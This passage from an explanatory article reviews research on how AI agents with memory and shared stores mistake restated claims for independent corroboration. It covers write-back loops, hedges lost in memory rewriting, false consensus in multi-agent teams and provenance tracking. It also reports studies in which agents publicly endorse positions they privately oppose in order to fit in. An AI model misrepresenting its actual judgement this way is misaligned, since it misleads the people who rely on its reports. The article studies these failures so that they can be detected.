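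The recognition test was probably easier, because the question drew attention to independence and the model could compare two papers side by side. Still, GPT-5.5 could make the connection when asked but didn't make it unprompted. On two further topics, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four calls in five to zero, and it still credited papers from independent trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the error in every call even with the labels and the instruction. These tests covered too few topics to show how common the gap between prompted and unprompted recognition is.

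People have a similar gap. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that participants who read articles that agreed with one another were as confident when all the articles relied on one primary source as when each had its own, even right after saying that separate sources were more believable. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, gave participants several numerical reports that were partly based on the same original number. Many participants counted that number more than once, although most had the mathematical skill to avoid it. Directing their attention to the separate numbers behind the reports had a large effect, much as grouping by trial did for GPT-5.5.

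### Older models and newer ones

The tests with news reprints, conflicting tables and web documents all used models from 2024 and 2025, many of them small. Newer models have done better in some tests, but not consistently. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional cases in which the evidence left the answer open. Each case contained original records and messengers who passed them on without adding anything.

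To separate copies from new evidence, the researchers started with one messenger who passed on a record once. They then had that messenger repeat it, next had a second messenger pass on the same record, and finally gave the second messenger a separate record. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each step moved the model's choices in the 300 most tightly controlled cases. Only the last step adds evidence, so a model that counts evidence correctly should score about zero in the first two columns and well above zero in the last.

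| Model | The messenger repeats the record | A second messenger passes on the same record | The second messenger has a separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

GPT-5.4 came close to the ideal. Claude Opus 4.7 did not, because repetition and a second messenger together moved its choices by 27 points, as much as a separate record did. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol's choices 23 points in the opposite direction, which is also a mistake because a repeated report is no weaker than a single one.

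When asked directly which record lay behind each message, all five models were right at least 97% of the time, so these errors don't come from a failure to trace the messages. How much the models used that knowledge also depended on what else was in the prompt. In another part of the benchmark, which also varied the sources' past accuracy, replacing a shared record with separate ones shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol's choices there followed past accuracy almost entirely. A good score on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model will count sources correctly on other kinds.

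Zhang and colleagues also gave three Qwen models general advice on weighing evidence, including an explicit warning not to treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent corroboration. The models already had a structured list of the sources and the record behind each report. Adding the advice increased the effect of a separate record by 19 to 22 points. But a second messenger with the same record still moved the models' choices by 8 to 17 points, compared with 12 to 17 before, so the advice did not clearly make copies count for less.

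More precise information about the sources may help the strongest models. Figures from Shao and colleagues imply that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combine reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires when the prompt states how strongly the reports depend on one another. However, the entries that E retrieves don't include this information.

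## Tracing a claim that returns through an agent's own notes

The researchers in those tests wrote the copies themselves. An agent with a memory can produce its own copies of a claim, one per session, even if no other agent or outside source repeats it.

### How one entry fills the retrieved list

Suppose B works alone and sets up a similar batch job every week. Its memory returns at most five entries per search, since each one takes up room in the prompt. One entry gives the request limit as 500 a minute, and the rest are about other things. Each week goes like this:

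1. B searches for the limit and retrieves the entry.
2. B answers from it and caps the job at 500.
3. B stores a note of what it did, including the figure.
4. The next week's search returns both the entry and the note, and B writes another.

After four weeks, five entries contain the figure, enough to fill all five places in the search results. The provider then cuts the limit to 300, and someone adds a correction. The search ranks entries by their similarity to B's query, which favors B's notes because B wrote each one in answer to nearly the same query. B will never see the correction unless it outranks at least one of the five. If B had written nothing, the original entry would have filled only one place, leaving four open.

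This failure can occur even if the model doesn't treat copies as confirmation. A model that counts sources perfectly will still answer 500 if all five entries in its prompt give that figure.

Builders of memory systems already know that repeated records can crowd search results. *MemX* (2026) describes test stores of up to 1,014 records where, without a duplicate filter, the top five results for some queries were all variants of one template. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes the same problem in stores that only add records, where a user who explains a task twice leaves two copies of every fact.

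Some products now add records by design. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a version that never overwrites an old fact but stores the new one beside it, and that stores facts the agent generated "with equal weight". Mem0 has good reasons for this, since overwriting sometimes destroyed useful history, and the new version's score on recalling what the assistant had said rose from 46.4 to 98.2 on one benchmark. The pipeline also removes duplicates, though the announcement doesn't explain whether this step catches rewordings. Mem0 reports that in the largest histories tested, similar content turns up repeatedly and the system can't always pick the right memory from the close matches.

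### The Memory Echo experiment

In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li and colleagues measured how strong this effect can get through write-back alone. They took 190 questions from four public benchmarks and, for each one, planted in the agent's memory a wrong answer taken from another question in the same benchmark. For a question about the user's last name before it changed, the right answer was Johnson and the planted one was "20".

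The experiment ran each question on four memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem) with three histories. In the first, the planted answer was only stored once. In the second, the system also retrieved it six times without writing anything. In the third, a new entry repeating the planted answer followed each of the six retrievals. All three histories then received the same verified correction. After 30 more searches that added no entries, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the question from the retrieved entries.

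The main measure, Echo Density, is the share of the retrieved list that the planted answer and its descendants occupy, with higher places counting for more:

Echo Density = Σ(wᵣ × bᵣ × sᵣ) / Σwᵣ

Here r is an entry's rank, and its weight wᵣ is 1/log₂(r + 1). The term bᵣ is 1 if the entry descends from the planted answer and 0 if it doesn't, and sᵣ is the entry's similarity in meaning to the planted answer, from 0 to 1.

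Suppose a search returns four entries, with the planted answer first and three unrelated ones below it. The weights are 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431, which add up to 2.562. Only the first entry counts, so the Echo Density is 1/2.562, or 0.390. If a correction instead ranks first, above four exact copies of the planted answer, the Echo Density is 0.661, so the planted answer still dominates the list by this measure.

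The table gives the range across the four memory systems.

| Measure | Stored once, or read six times | Read and written back six times |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Density before the correction | 0.390–0.402 | 0.932 |
| Questions for which the search found the correction | 100% | 69–80% |
| Average Echo Density over the 30 later searches | 0.190–0.195 | 0.658–0.677 |
| Correct final answers | 98.4% | 64.2–68.4% |
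| Final answers that repeated the planted one | 0% | 19.5–23.2% |

Reading alone had no effect on the figures, which in each memory system were the same for six retrievals as for a single stored entry. A memory that ranks recently used entries higher might behave differently. With write-back, Echo Density reached 0.932. A list of five that includes any unrelated entry can score at most 0.87, so the planted answer's family must have filled all five places for at least about half of the questions.

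Two further measures track the old claim after the correction. The Reconsolidation Resistance Index averages two fractions: the share of the old claim's Echo Density that remains after the correction, and the old claim's share of the space that it and the correction occupy together. For retrieved entries, the index was about 0.45 without write-back and between 0.76 and 0.79 with it. The Decision Contamination Effect is based on the agent's answer, which a judge scores from 0 to 4 for agreement with the planted claim and again for agreement with the correct answer. The effect is the first score minus the second, divided by 4, with negative results set to zero.

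Echo Density hardly changed during the 30 later searches. In A-MEM, for example, it stayed between 0.651 and 0.667. This is expected, because nothing was being written to the store. Once B has filled its memory with copies, neither a later rule against write-back nor a correction to the original entry will remove them.

### Crowded out or outvoted

Write-back can spoil an answer by keeping the correction out of the prompt, or by surrounding it with copies of the old claim. Both seem to have happened here. For the question about the last name, all five retrieved entries descended from the planted answer, and the model answered "20". For a question about when someone had a picnic, the correction ranked first just after it arrived, above four descendants of a wrong date, but the final answer was the wrong date.

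With write-back, about a third of final answers were wrong, but only about a fifth of all answers repeated the planted claim. The other errors may include cases where the model recognized that "20" could not be a last name but had no better answer available. For a yes-or-no question about two bands, the planted answer was "MiMA". Notes derived from it filled the whole list, but the model still answered correctly, presumably from its own knowledge or by guessing. An outdated request limit would be much harder to spot than these planted answers, so a believable error might have caused more wrong answers.

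### How far the result carries

Other features of the experiment probably make the effect larger than it would be in practice. The researchers planted the claims and scripted the write-backs, so no agent decided what to store. The scripted entries quoted the question word for word, which almost guaranteed them a high rank, and then repeated the planted answer "for future use". A real agent would vary its wording and sometimes write nothing.

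The stores also seem to have been tiny. In the paper's printed examples, the first search returns only four entries: the planted answer and three fillers. If that was the whole store, the correction brought it to about five, and without write-back the search results would have had room for every entry, including the correction. In a store with thousands of entries, the correction would have to compete with many more entries for a place in the results in all three histories, and the gap between the histories might be smaller.

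The four memory systems also don't provide four separate confirmations. A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem produced the same average Echo Density, to three decimal places, on each of the 30 later searches, probably because they were running almost the same search over the same text. GPT-5.6 judged the answers, and no person checked the borderline ones.

The experiment shows that write-back can do serious damage but reading does none, at least in a store like this one. It does not estimate how often the loop occurs in ordinary use.

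### Loops that nobody scripted

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the model write its own entries. At each step, the model drew some entries from a store that never deleted anything, used them to answer a question and stored the answer. The researchers tracked the share of false entries over 150 steps.

Suppose such a store holds n entries, a share f of them is false, and the next entry is false with probability G. Adding that entry changes the false share by (G − f)/(n + 1) on average. The false share therefore tends to grow whenever the model's new entries are false more often than the existing ones.

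A model that always went with the majority of five entries drawn at random would write a false entry only 6% of the time if 20% of the store were false, so the share of false entries would fall. If 80% were false, it would write a false entry 94% of the time, and the share would rise. Real models don't follow the majority this strictly, but Chen and colleagues found that their models also became more likely to copy a false claim as they retrieved more entries containing it.

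Most runs therefore ended near one extreme or the other. Of 220 runs that started with 90% false entries, only 3.6% finished with between about 31% and 51% false, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. Using more capable models didn't prevent the false claim from taking over, and it ended up dominant in 85% of runs with frontier models, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When every retrieved entry was false, prior knowledge reduced how often models copied the claim, from 71% of the time for the real facts they knew least well to 41% for those they knew best.

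These runs began with false entries already in the store, so they don't show how often the loop starts. They also retrieved entries at random. With similarity search instead, the share of runs in which the false claim took over changed by 50 percentage points, so the figures above shouldn't be applied to an ordinary memory product.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied a looser version of the loop, in which agents learn rules from their own past attempts at a task. In one comparison, the agents wrote guidance for each task and either discarded it afterwards or kept it. Discarding it gave better results in all four settings. Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7% of household tasks in a text-based simulation when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

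The agents that discarded their guidance still kept records of what they had done and whether it worked, so this isn't an argument against memory. It also doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, since a bad rule can do harm the first time an agent reads it. But Wang and colleagues point out a way for an error to return after it is deleted. An agent that follows a bad rule leaves a record of its actions, and it may later derive the same rule from that record. In most of the settings they examined, rules written from records made under a harmful rule were more often harmful themselves, though they give no counts and don't claim to have shown cause.

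A stored answer removes an agent's reason to check whether its notes still match the world. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain kind of request always fails, so it never makes the request again and never discovers the mistake. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured something similar by changing a tool without telling the agent, after the agent had used it successfully. Agents with earlier experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. Agents new to the task did so in every run when only the documentation gave the required fields, and in 70% of runs when a number had changed its meaning.

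Xu and colleagues also found that histories written by researchers can hide this problem. If one shows the agent checking the tool, the agent copies that check along with everything else. Such histories can therefore understate a failure as well as exaggerate it.

### Hedges that disappear when a memory is rewritten

The planted answers in the Memory Echo experiment were unhedged from the start. A real claim may start out hedged, as the forum post about the request limit did, and lose the hedge when a product rewrites it for storage. Kwon tested how agents act on hedged and unhedged claims in *Manufactured Confidence*, and he also followed a remark through this rewriting.

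He gave mem0 and LangMem five versions of the claim that a user called Alice had become an administrator. One version came between a complaint about the coffee machine and a goodbye, and mem0 stored it as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." The entry omits the speaker and the casual setting and replaces a vague "last Friday" with a date, which makes it look like a personnel record. Both products turned all five versions into statements of this kind. Using other models for the rewriting made little difference.

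None of those five remarks contained a word like "probably", so they show the loss of a source and a setting more than the loss of an explicit hedge. Kwon tested explicit hedges on Zep, a product that stores facts as a graph, using 12 invented people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" in 11 of 12 cases, and it dropped the attribution from claims attributed to somebody in all 12. Zep also kept the original message, but an agent could retrieve the unqualified version.

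Saving each message word for word preserved its casual wording, but only one of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took that wording into account. Telling the rewriting model to keep hedges and attributions worked better. Wrong grants of access based on hedged hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were originally confident.

In a loop, the first rewrite matters most, because once an entry has lost its "probably", B has no hedge to carry into the notes it derives from that entry. Even if the hedged original survives, the search won't rank it above the unhedged versions. In these tests, the system mem0 used to compare meanings rated a sentence with "probably", "might" or "reportedly" about as close to the unhedged claim as a confident paraphrase. The original would then be one hedged entry among several unhedged ones. It is unclear how quickly this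 happens in a running agent, because Kwon followed each remark through only one rewrite.

### A check to run on a real system

Anyone with access to an agent's memory can repeat the central comparison without scripted notes. They need a set of questions, perhaps 50, for which the right answer has changed or the memory contains a plausible mistake.

1. Make three copies of the store, at its normal size, with the old answer in each.
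2. Run the same six sessions on every copy. In the first, block all writing. In the second, let the agent write as it normally would. In the third, block the agent's notes and add the same number of entries on unrelated subjects.
3. Add the same correction to all three.
4. Block writing everywhere, ask the final question, and save the list of retrieved entries along with the answer.

The third copy controls for store size, since write-back also makes the store bigger. Li and colleagues had no such control. If accuracy falls as much with unrelated entries as with the agent's own notes, the drop comes from search getting worse as the store grows, rather than from repetition.

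For each question, the tester should compare the answers from the first two copies and count the switches in each direction. A drop as large as the one in the Memory Echo experiment would turn about 15 right answers out of 50 into wrong ones, with few or no switches the other way. The tester should also score each history separately. The Memory Echo paper's headline accuracy before any remedy, 82.5%, matches the average of its read-only and write-back histories, but one scored 98% and the other 67%, a gap the combined figure doesn't show. Each run is also worth repeating several times, because the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that the same starting store can end up clean in one run and captured in the next.

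When the write-back copy gives a wrong answer, the saved list shows whether the correction reached the model. If it didn't, the tester can add the correction to the prompt by hand and ask again. A right answer then suggests that the search was at fault, and the remedy is to retrieve entries that don't all share one origin, as the serving method in the Memory Echo paper is meant to do. If the answer is still wrong, the model is probably giving weight to the copies, and better retrieval of the correction won't be enough.

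## Tracing one source through a team with shared memory

In a single agent's memory, every copy comes from the same writer. In a team, the copies carry different names and each agent may also bring in sources of its own, so a tester needs a fuller record to tell copying from confirmation:

- every write, with its author, text and time
- every retrieval, with the entries that the search returned
- the true ancestry of every outside input, which in practice means that the tester writes the inputs
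- the answer of a reader who has only the store to go on

The tester also has to know where the inputs came from, because a log of retrievals wouldn't show, for instance, that a blog post D found elsewhere had copied A's forum post. The reader's answer shows whether any of this mattered. But if E could also look up the provider's documentation, it might give the right limit even if the store was bad.

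### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, by Li and colleagues, introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, a test bed with all four records. Six agents work for six rounds. In each round, every agent receives any documents assigned to it, sees the shared entries and proposes one-sentence claims. A rule determines which claims enter the store, and every agent can retrieve the admitted claims from the next round on. In the last round, a reader running on the same model as the agents uses the store to answer one question.

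The researchers ran 100 configurations (scenarios with fixed settings and invented facts) on each of four model families: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In one scenario, an agent reads that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that the board appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives a register document confirming Kyle's appointment.

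To trace the claims that agents write, the benchmark depends on the agents' own declarations of which shared entries they relied on, and Qwen's agents made none in the core set of 60 configurations. Tracing citations and declarations is also a poor way to find false claims. When the store accepted everything, tracing flagged 176 false claims from Llama's agents, while a grader that read each sentence found 735. For Claude's agents, tracing flagged 324 and the grader found only 56, because many of their sentences cited a false document only to hedge or comment on it. The grader was itself a language model, and it agreed with a person's blind labels on 87% of 120 sentences. A tester should therefore judge truth from the text and use the trace only to find a claim's origin.

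The table shows how often the reader gave only the false answer, depending on what was in the store. It pools the four families and all the admission rules the benchmark compares.

| Entries the reader could see | Questions | Only the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| One false, none true | 553 | 98% |
| Two false, none true | 22 | 95% |
| Three or more false, none true | 57 | 89% |
| One false, at least one true | 160 | 15% |
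| Two false, at least one true | 8 | 0% |
| Three or more false, at least one true | 24 | 42% |

When nothing in the store contradicted a single false entry, readers repeated it in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the family. The prompt called the entries "vetted beliefs" and told readers to use nothing else, so readers that repeated a false entry were following instructions, and the rate isn't quite a measure of gullibility. It does show that readers instructed this way offer almost no protection against a false entry that nothing else in the store contradicts.

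Having a true entry alongside the false one helped a great deal, though the 15% figure overstates the effect because readers named both answers in another 46 of those 160 cases. With these included, the false answer appeared in 60% of Qwen's replies but only 16% of Claude's. All the cases with both entries also come from one type of scenario, in which an official document later confirms the truth. A true entry without that confirmation might help less.

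The last row is the benchmark's closest match to E's problem, with several restatements of a false claim against a true one. The rise from 15% to 42% is what we would expect if readers counted copies, but it is based on 24 questions. It may also reflect a different mix of models, because Llama's agents wrote far more false entries than the other models' agents.

### When the agents could not read the store

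To measure the harm from the loop itself, Li and colleagues repeated the 60 core configurations with Qwen and Claude but stopped the agents from retrieving shared entries. In both versions, the store accepted every claim and the final reader could see the store.

| Measure | Qwen, reading | Qwen, not reading | Claude, reading | Claude, not reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per configuration | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
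| Claims that declared a shared entry as their basis | 0 | 0 | 189 | 0 |
| False entries written | 33 | 33 | 28 | 27 |
| Configurations with a false entry in the store | 55% | 55% | 42% | 45% |
| Reads while the store held a false entry | 147 | 147 | 115 | 122 |
| False final answers | 30% | 25% | 27% | 23% |

Without access to the store, Claude's agents made about a quarter as many claims, yet the store ended up with almost as many false entries as before. False answers became slightly rarer in both families, but only by two or three configurations out of 60, which could easily be chance. On these numbers, nearly all the damage came from the first false write rather than from the loop.

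That is probably right for this set-up, but the run was a weak test of repetition because it had so few false copies to remove. Qwen wrote 33 false entries in 33 configurations, exactly one each, and Claude wrote 28 in 25. Claude's agents talked a lot after reading the store, but the benchmark's counts imply that of their roughly 500 claims, 28 asserted the falsehood, 119 asserted the truth and the rest did neither. Only Llama's agents repeated falsehoods often, with 735 false entries in 63 of their 100 configurations, or about 12 per affected store. The researchers didn't run Llama without access to the store.

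The exposure measure can't detect repetition because it counts every read made while the store held at least one false entry, whether it held one or twelve. Repetition also has little room to change the final answers, since a single uncontested false entry already misleads the reader 98% of the time. Llama's readers gave the false answer in 47% of configurations and Qwen's in 45%, although Llama's affected stores held about twelve times as many false entries.

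Copies of a claim can do more harm once another entry in the store contradicts them. In the Memory Echo experiment, the damage appeared when a correction had to compete with entries derived from the old claim. The Correlated Promotion Benchmark reveals little about that stage because none of the rules it compares ever retracts an entry, and all 1,695 false entries admitted across its runs stayed in the store. Copies could also help a false claim pass an admission rule that counts supporters, but Li and colleagues say they have not tested this. The benchmark also doesn't record the reader's confidence, so it would miss overconfidence in a true claim.

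This suggests to a builder that keeping out the first false entry matters most for facts that only one source covers. Limiting copies matters more when the store is likely to hold both sides of a disagreement.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) used another method to separate the effect of interaction from the effect of false input. Three agents running on the same model debated a question after one, two or all three had read a false passage. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote of three separate answers from the model, with the same number misinformed. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly more accurate than the vote, and on questions of moral judgement it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. With two or three, debate was often more accurate, by up to 24 points.

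All the misinformed agents in a group had read the same passage, so when there were two of them, a plain vote gave one false source a majority. Discussion sometimes reversed the result, presumably because the models knew enough about the subject to object. A team discussing the request limit of an obscure service would have no such knowledge. Comparing a team only with a well-informed single agent would not have revealed any of this, so a tester should give the comparison group the same false inputs as the team.

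### Five analysts and one feed

Agents can also reach a false consensus without reading one another's work. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave five analyst agents running on the same model the same feed of social media posts about a news event. Each analyst wrote a report before learning which rumour the researchers were testing, then judged whether the feed supported that rumour. The test covered 1,090 rumours from six events. No single post established any of the rumours.

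The researchers combined the analysts' work by majority vote and, separately, by having a judge read the original feed and all five reports. Depending on the group of models, the vote accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours and the judge accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. Individual analysts had accepted a little over 70% on average, so neither method filtered out many of the mistakes. Hu and colleagues warn that a later reader may take such agreement for independent corroboration. The percentages don't show how often analysts would accept rumours from ordinary news feeds, because the researchers designed these feeds to mislead.

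The judge made the mistake even though it could see the feed and that all five reports came from it. It may not have counted the reports as five confirmations, since analysts who saw only the feed made the same mistake. Either way, the review added little protection because the judge was looking at the same evidence. A reviewer with a different source would have been a better check.

### Errors that spread through reused text

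In many teams, agents pass messages or drafts directly to one another, and each later agent works from the earlier text. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a false claim spreads this way. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it. They defined false consensus as the point at which the share of such agents passes a threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds.

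Researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and ran teams of three or four agents on six popular frameworks. In five frameworks every agent adopted the claim, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some of these teams had an agent assigned to review the work. In the two frameworks built around a coordinator, the claim reached every agent when it started with the coordinator, but only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other when it started with an ordinary worker.

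Xie and colleagues model the spread with a formula borrowed from the study of epidemics. If each upstream agent that holds the claim has a chance β of passing it on in a given round, an agent that reads k of them adopts it with probability:

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

For five agents who all read one another, the estimated β was 0.37. The chance of adoption is then 37% after reading one such agent, 60% after two and 84% after four. In the formula, every repetition is another chance to persuade, whether or not it adds evidence.

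In the model, a claim can grow from a small start only if β multiplied by ρ exceeds δ, the rate at which agents drop the claim. The spectral radius of the network, ρ, measures how densely the agents' outputs feed back into one another. In a team of n agents who all read everything, ρ is n − 1. A shared store comes close to this case because every writer can reach every later reader. With five agents and a δ of 0.025, β multiplied by ρ is 1.48, so the claim spreads easily.

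The estimates come from a calibration run in which agents passed around a meaningless codeword, so they measure how readily text spreads more than what agents believe. The condition also misses some cases. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero because nothing returns to an earlier agent, but the codeword still reached 92% of the agents.

The figures of 89% to 100% should be read with similar care, because agents give their own instructions more weight than other text. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it corrupted the final product in 46.7% of tasks in one setting and at most about 12% in each of the others. Deceptively worded messages corrupted it far more often. An entry in a shared memory is more like an ordinary message than an instruction, unless the system's prompt tells agents to trust the memory.

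Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections face more resistance. A correction at the second step came after 1.0 contaminated rounds on average, one at the fourth after 2.9, and one at the sixth after 3.9. These figures show how much contaminated text had built up by then, not whether later corrections failed more often.

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false claim survives after a discussion ends and only a memory of it remains. The study used 4,838 multiple-choice questions and 13 models. Each model answered first alone, then after a discussion in which the other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer. In the long-term version, the system condensed the discussion into a short summary of beliefs, and the model answered later with only that summary. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

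| Model | Ordinary group, straight after | Ordinary group, from the summary | Group with assigned roles, straight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% |

The assigned roles included one agent that posed as an expert and another that expressed doubts before agreeing. GPT-5 mostly recovered once the discussion was gone, while Claude 3.5 Haiku kept nearly all of its new errors and Llama 3.1 8B got worse. These are all older models, and they differ so much that a builder would have to test the specific model they use.

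For the group with roles, Xu and colleagues report that the summary reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate only to 55.6%, but reduced GPT-5's to 1.67%. The GPT-5 figure doesn't fit their other results. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong when working alone, so losing 1.67% of its correct answers would leave it wrong on at most 19%, but the paper gives its error rate in that condition as 39.3%. Several other models' figures for that condition have the same inconsistency. The table's figures for ordinary groups don't, so they are safer evidence that GPT-5 recovers.

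For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single agent in an ordinary group turned about 37% of correct answers into wrong ones, and seven agents turned about 56%. As in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, much of the harm came with the first false statement. The other agents also made up supporting details, so repetition isn't the only possible reason for the rest of the harm. A model might have changed its answer because of those details, because so many agents agreed, or to avoid standing out.

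### Agreeing in order to fit in

False corroboration misleads an agent that treats other agents' statements as evidence. It differs from conformity, in which an agent changes its answer to avoid standing out. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard made a similar distinction in 1955 between informational influence, where people treat others as a source of information, and normative influence, where they want to be accepted or avoid conflict.

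Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, separated the two by asking whether a group should display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer. The prompt gave the model a private preference and stated that other members preferred the other fruit. A single sentence then specified whether the model's vote would be secret or visible to everyone. The other members had no extra information in either case, so any difference in the model's votes must come from their being visible. Four of six models followed the others more often when the vote was public. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so when the vote would also affect a performance review or the group would go on working together.

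In another condition, the other members had seen the room and noted its wall color and lighting, which gave the model a reason to value their opinion. Five of the six models then followed them more often, even in a secret ballot. Only Llama 3.1 8B responded to neither kind of influence.

Agents can conform without changing their beliefs. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, put 20 agents in a discussion and told 16 of them that they privately opposed a policy but believed most others supported it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these opponents publicly supported the policy or stayed neutral, both of which counted as conforming. Their instructions also said they wanted to fit in. When the researchers removed that instruction and the claim about what others thought, 52% to 92% still conformed.

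*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes false consensus to conformity and to the tendency of similar models to make the same errors. A shared source is a third cause. E can mistake four restatements of one claim for four independent findings even though it reads the store alone and nobody is watching its answer, and even if the agents that wrote the entries all run on different models.

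Conformity and double counting therefore need different remedies. A secret ballot reduces the pressure to conform, but the four votes still rest on one forum post. Labelling the four entries with their common source addresses the double counting, but an agent that tends to agree with its team may still go along with them.

In a shared memory, conformity can also produce false corroboration. If each of the 16 reluctant agents stored its public statement, a later reader would find apparent endorsements from agents that privately disagreed. A team can reduce this risk by having each agent record its own judgement before it sees anyone else's.

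A tester can find out which problem a team has by varying the two conditions separately. In the first pair of runs, the entries stay the same, but one prompt says the team will see the answer and the other says nobody will. A change between these runs points to conformity. In the second pair, the answer stays private and only one prompt names the entries' common source. If acceptance falls when the source is named, the agent had been treating the entries as separate evidence.

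## Recording where each entry came from

A prompt can include the shared source of several entries only if the store holds that information. The best time to record it is when an agent writes each entry, while the system still has the agent's prompt.

### The fields an entry needs

In their survey, Ding and colleagues ask which source, timestamp and transformation produced each stored item. To tell copies from confirmation, a store needs slightly more detail:

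- the writer, including the session and the model it ran on
- the time of writing
- the parent entries, from which the writer derived this one
- the root sources, worked out from the parents and from anything the writer consulted outside the store
- the kind of entry: observation, inference or restatement

An observation reports something the writer got directly from outside the store, such as a document or a test result. An inference draws a new conclusion from its parents. For example, if one entry records a limit of 500 requests a minute and another records that a job needs 10,000 requests, an agent can infer that the job will take at least 20 minutes. A restatement only repeats a parent.

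One note can mix these kinds. Suppose B repeats A's figure and adds that its own job ran without errors at 480 requests a minute. B should store the restated figure and the observed run as separate entries, because only the run adds evidence.

Each root source also needs a stable identifier. If four agents find the same forum post separately and the system gives each visit a new identifier, it will count one post as four sources. Identifying the post by its web address and a fingerprint of its text (a short code computed from the content) would prevent this in most cases. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) also recommends keeping the version of the source and the reason behind each claim. The version matters for sources that can change, such as a documentation page that may give a different limit next month.

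Some systems already keep simple records of this kind. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores facts from scientific papers in a file outside the prompt. Each fact is linked to its paper and labelled as supporting the claim, refuting it or doing neither. The facts come straight from papers, so they need no parent entries. However, two papers from one clinical trial would still look like two sources unless the file also named the trial.

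### Computing the root sources

An entry's root sources are the sources its writer consulted directly for the claim, plus the root sources of all its parents:

roots(entry) = direct sources ∪ roots(parent 1) ∪ roots(parent 2) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means that the sets are merged and duplicates dropped. The system can do this each time an agent writes:

1. Take the new entry with its list of parents and direct sources.
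2. Check that every parent exists and is older than the new entry.
3. Merge the parents' stored root sets and add the direct sources.
4. If the result is empty, mark the origin as unknown.

There is no need to trace the ancestry any further back, because each parent's root set already includes everything behind it.

Suppose E tests the service instead of storing "limit confirmed by four agents". E raises its request rate until the service starts refusing requests, just above 500 a minute, and stores the result.

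| Entry | Writer | Kind | Parents | Direct source | Root sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Observation | None | Forum post | Forum post |
| 2 | B | Restatement | 1 | None | Forum post |
| 3 | C | Restatement | 1 | None | Forum post |
| 4 | D | Restatement | 1, 2, 3 | None | Forum post |
| 5 | E | Observation | None | Live test | Live test |

The five entries have two root sources between them. Entry 4 has three parents, but all three lead back to the forum post.

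A reader should merge the root sets before counting sources. If another agent writes a summary based on entries 1 and 5, the summary's root set contains two sources. Adding up the sizes of all six sets would then give seven, even though the entries have only two distinct sources.

### Rejecting cycles

In a cycle, an entry is its own ancestor. Suppose A returns, sees B's note and edits entry 1 to say that B uses the same figure, listing entry 2 as a parent. Entry 2 already has entry 1 as its parent, so each now appears to support the other. If somebody later withdraws the forum post, each entry still has a parent that appears to support it.

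Merging entries can also create a cycle. If entry 2 descends from entry 1 and is a parent of entry 4, a clean-up step that combines entries 1 and 4 produces a record that is both an ancestor and a child of entry 2.

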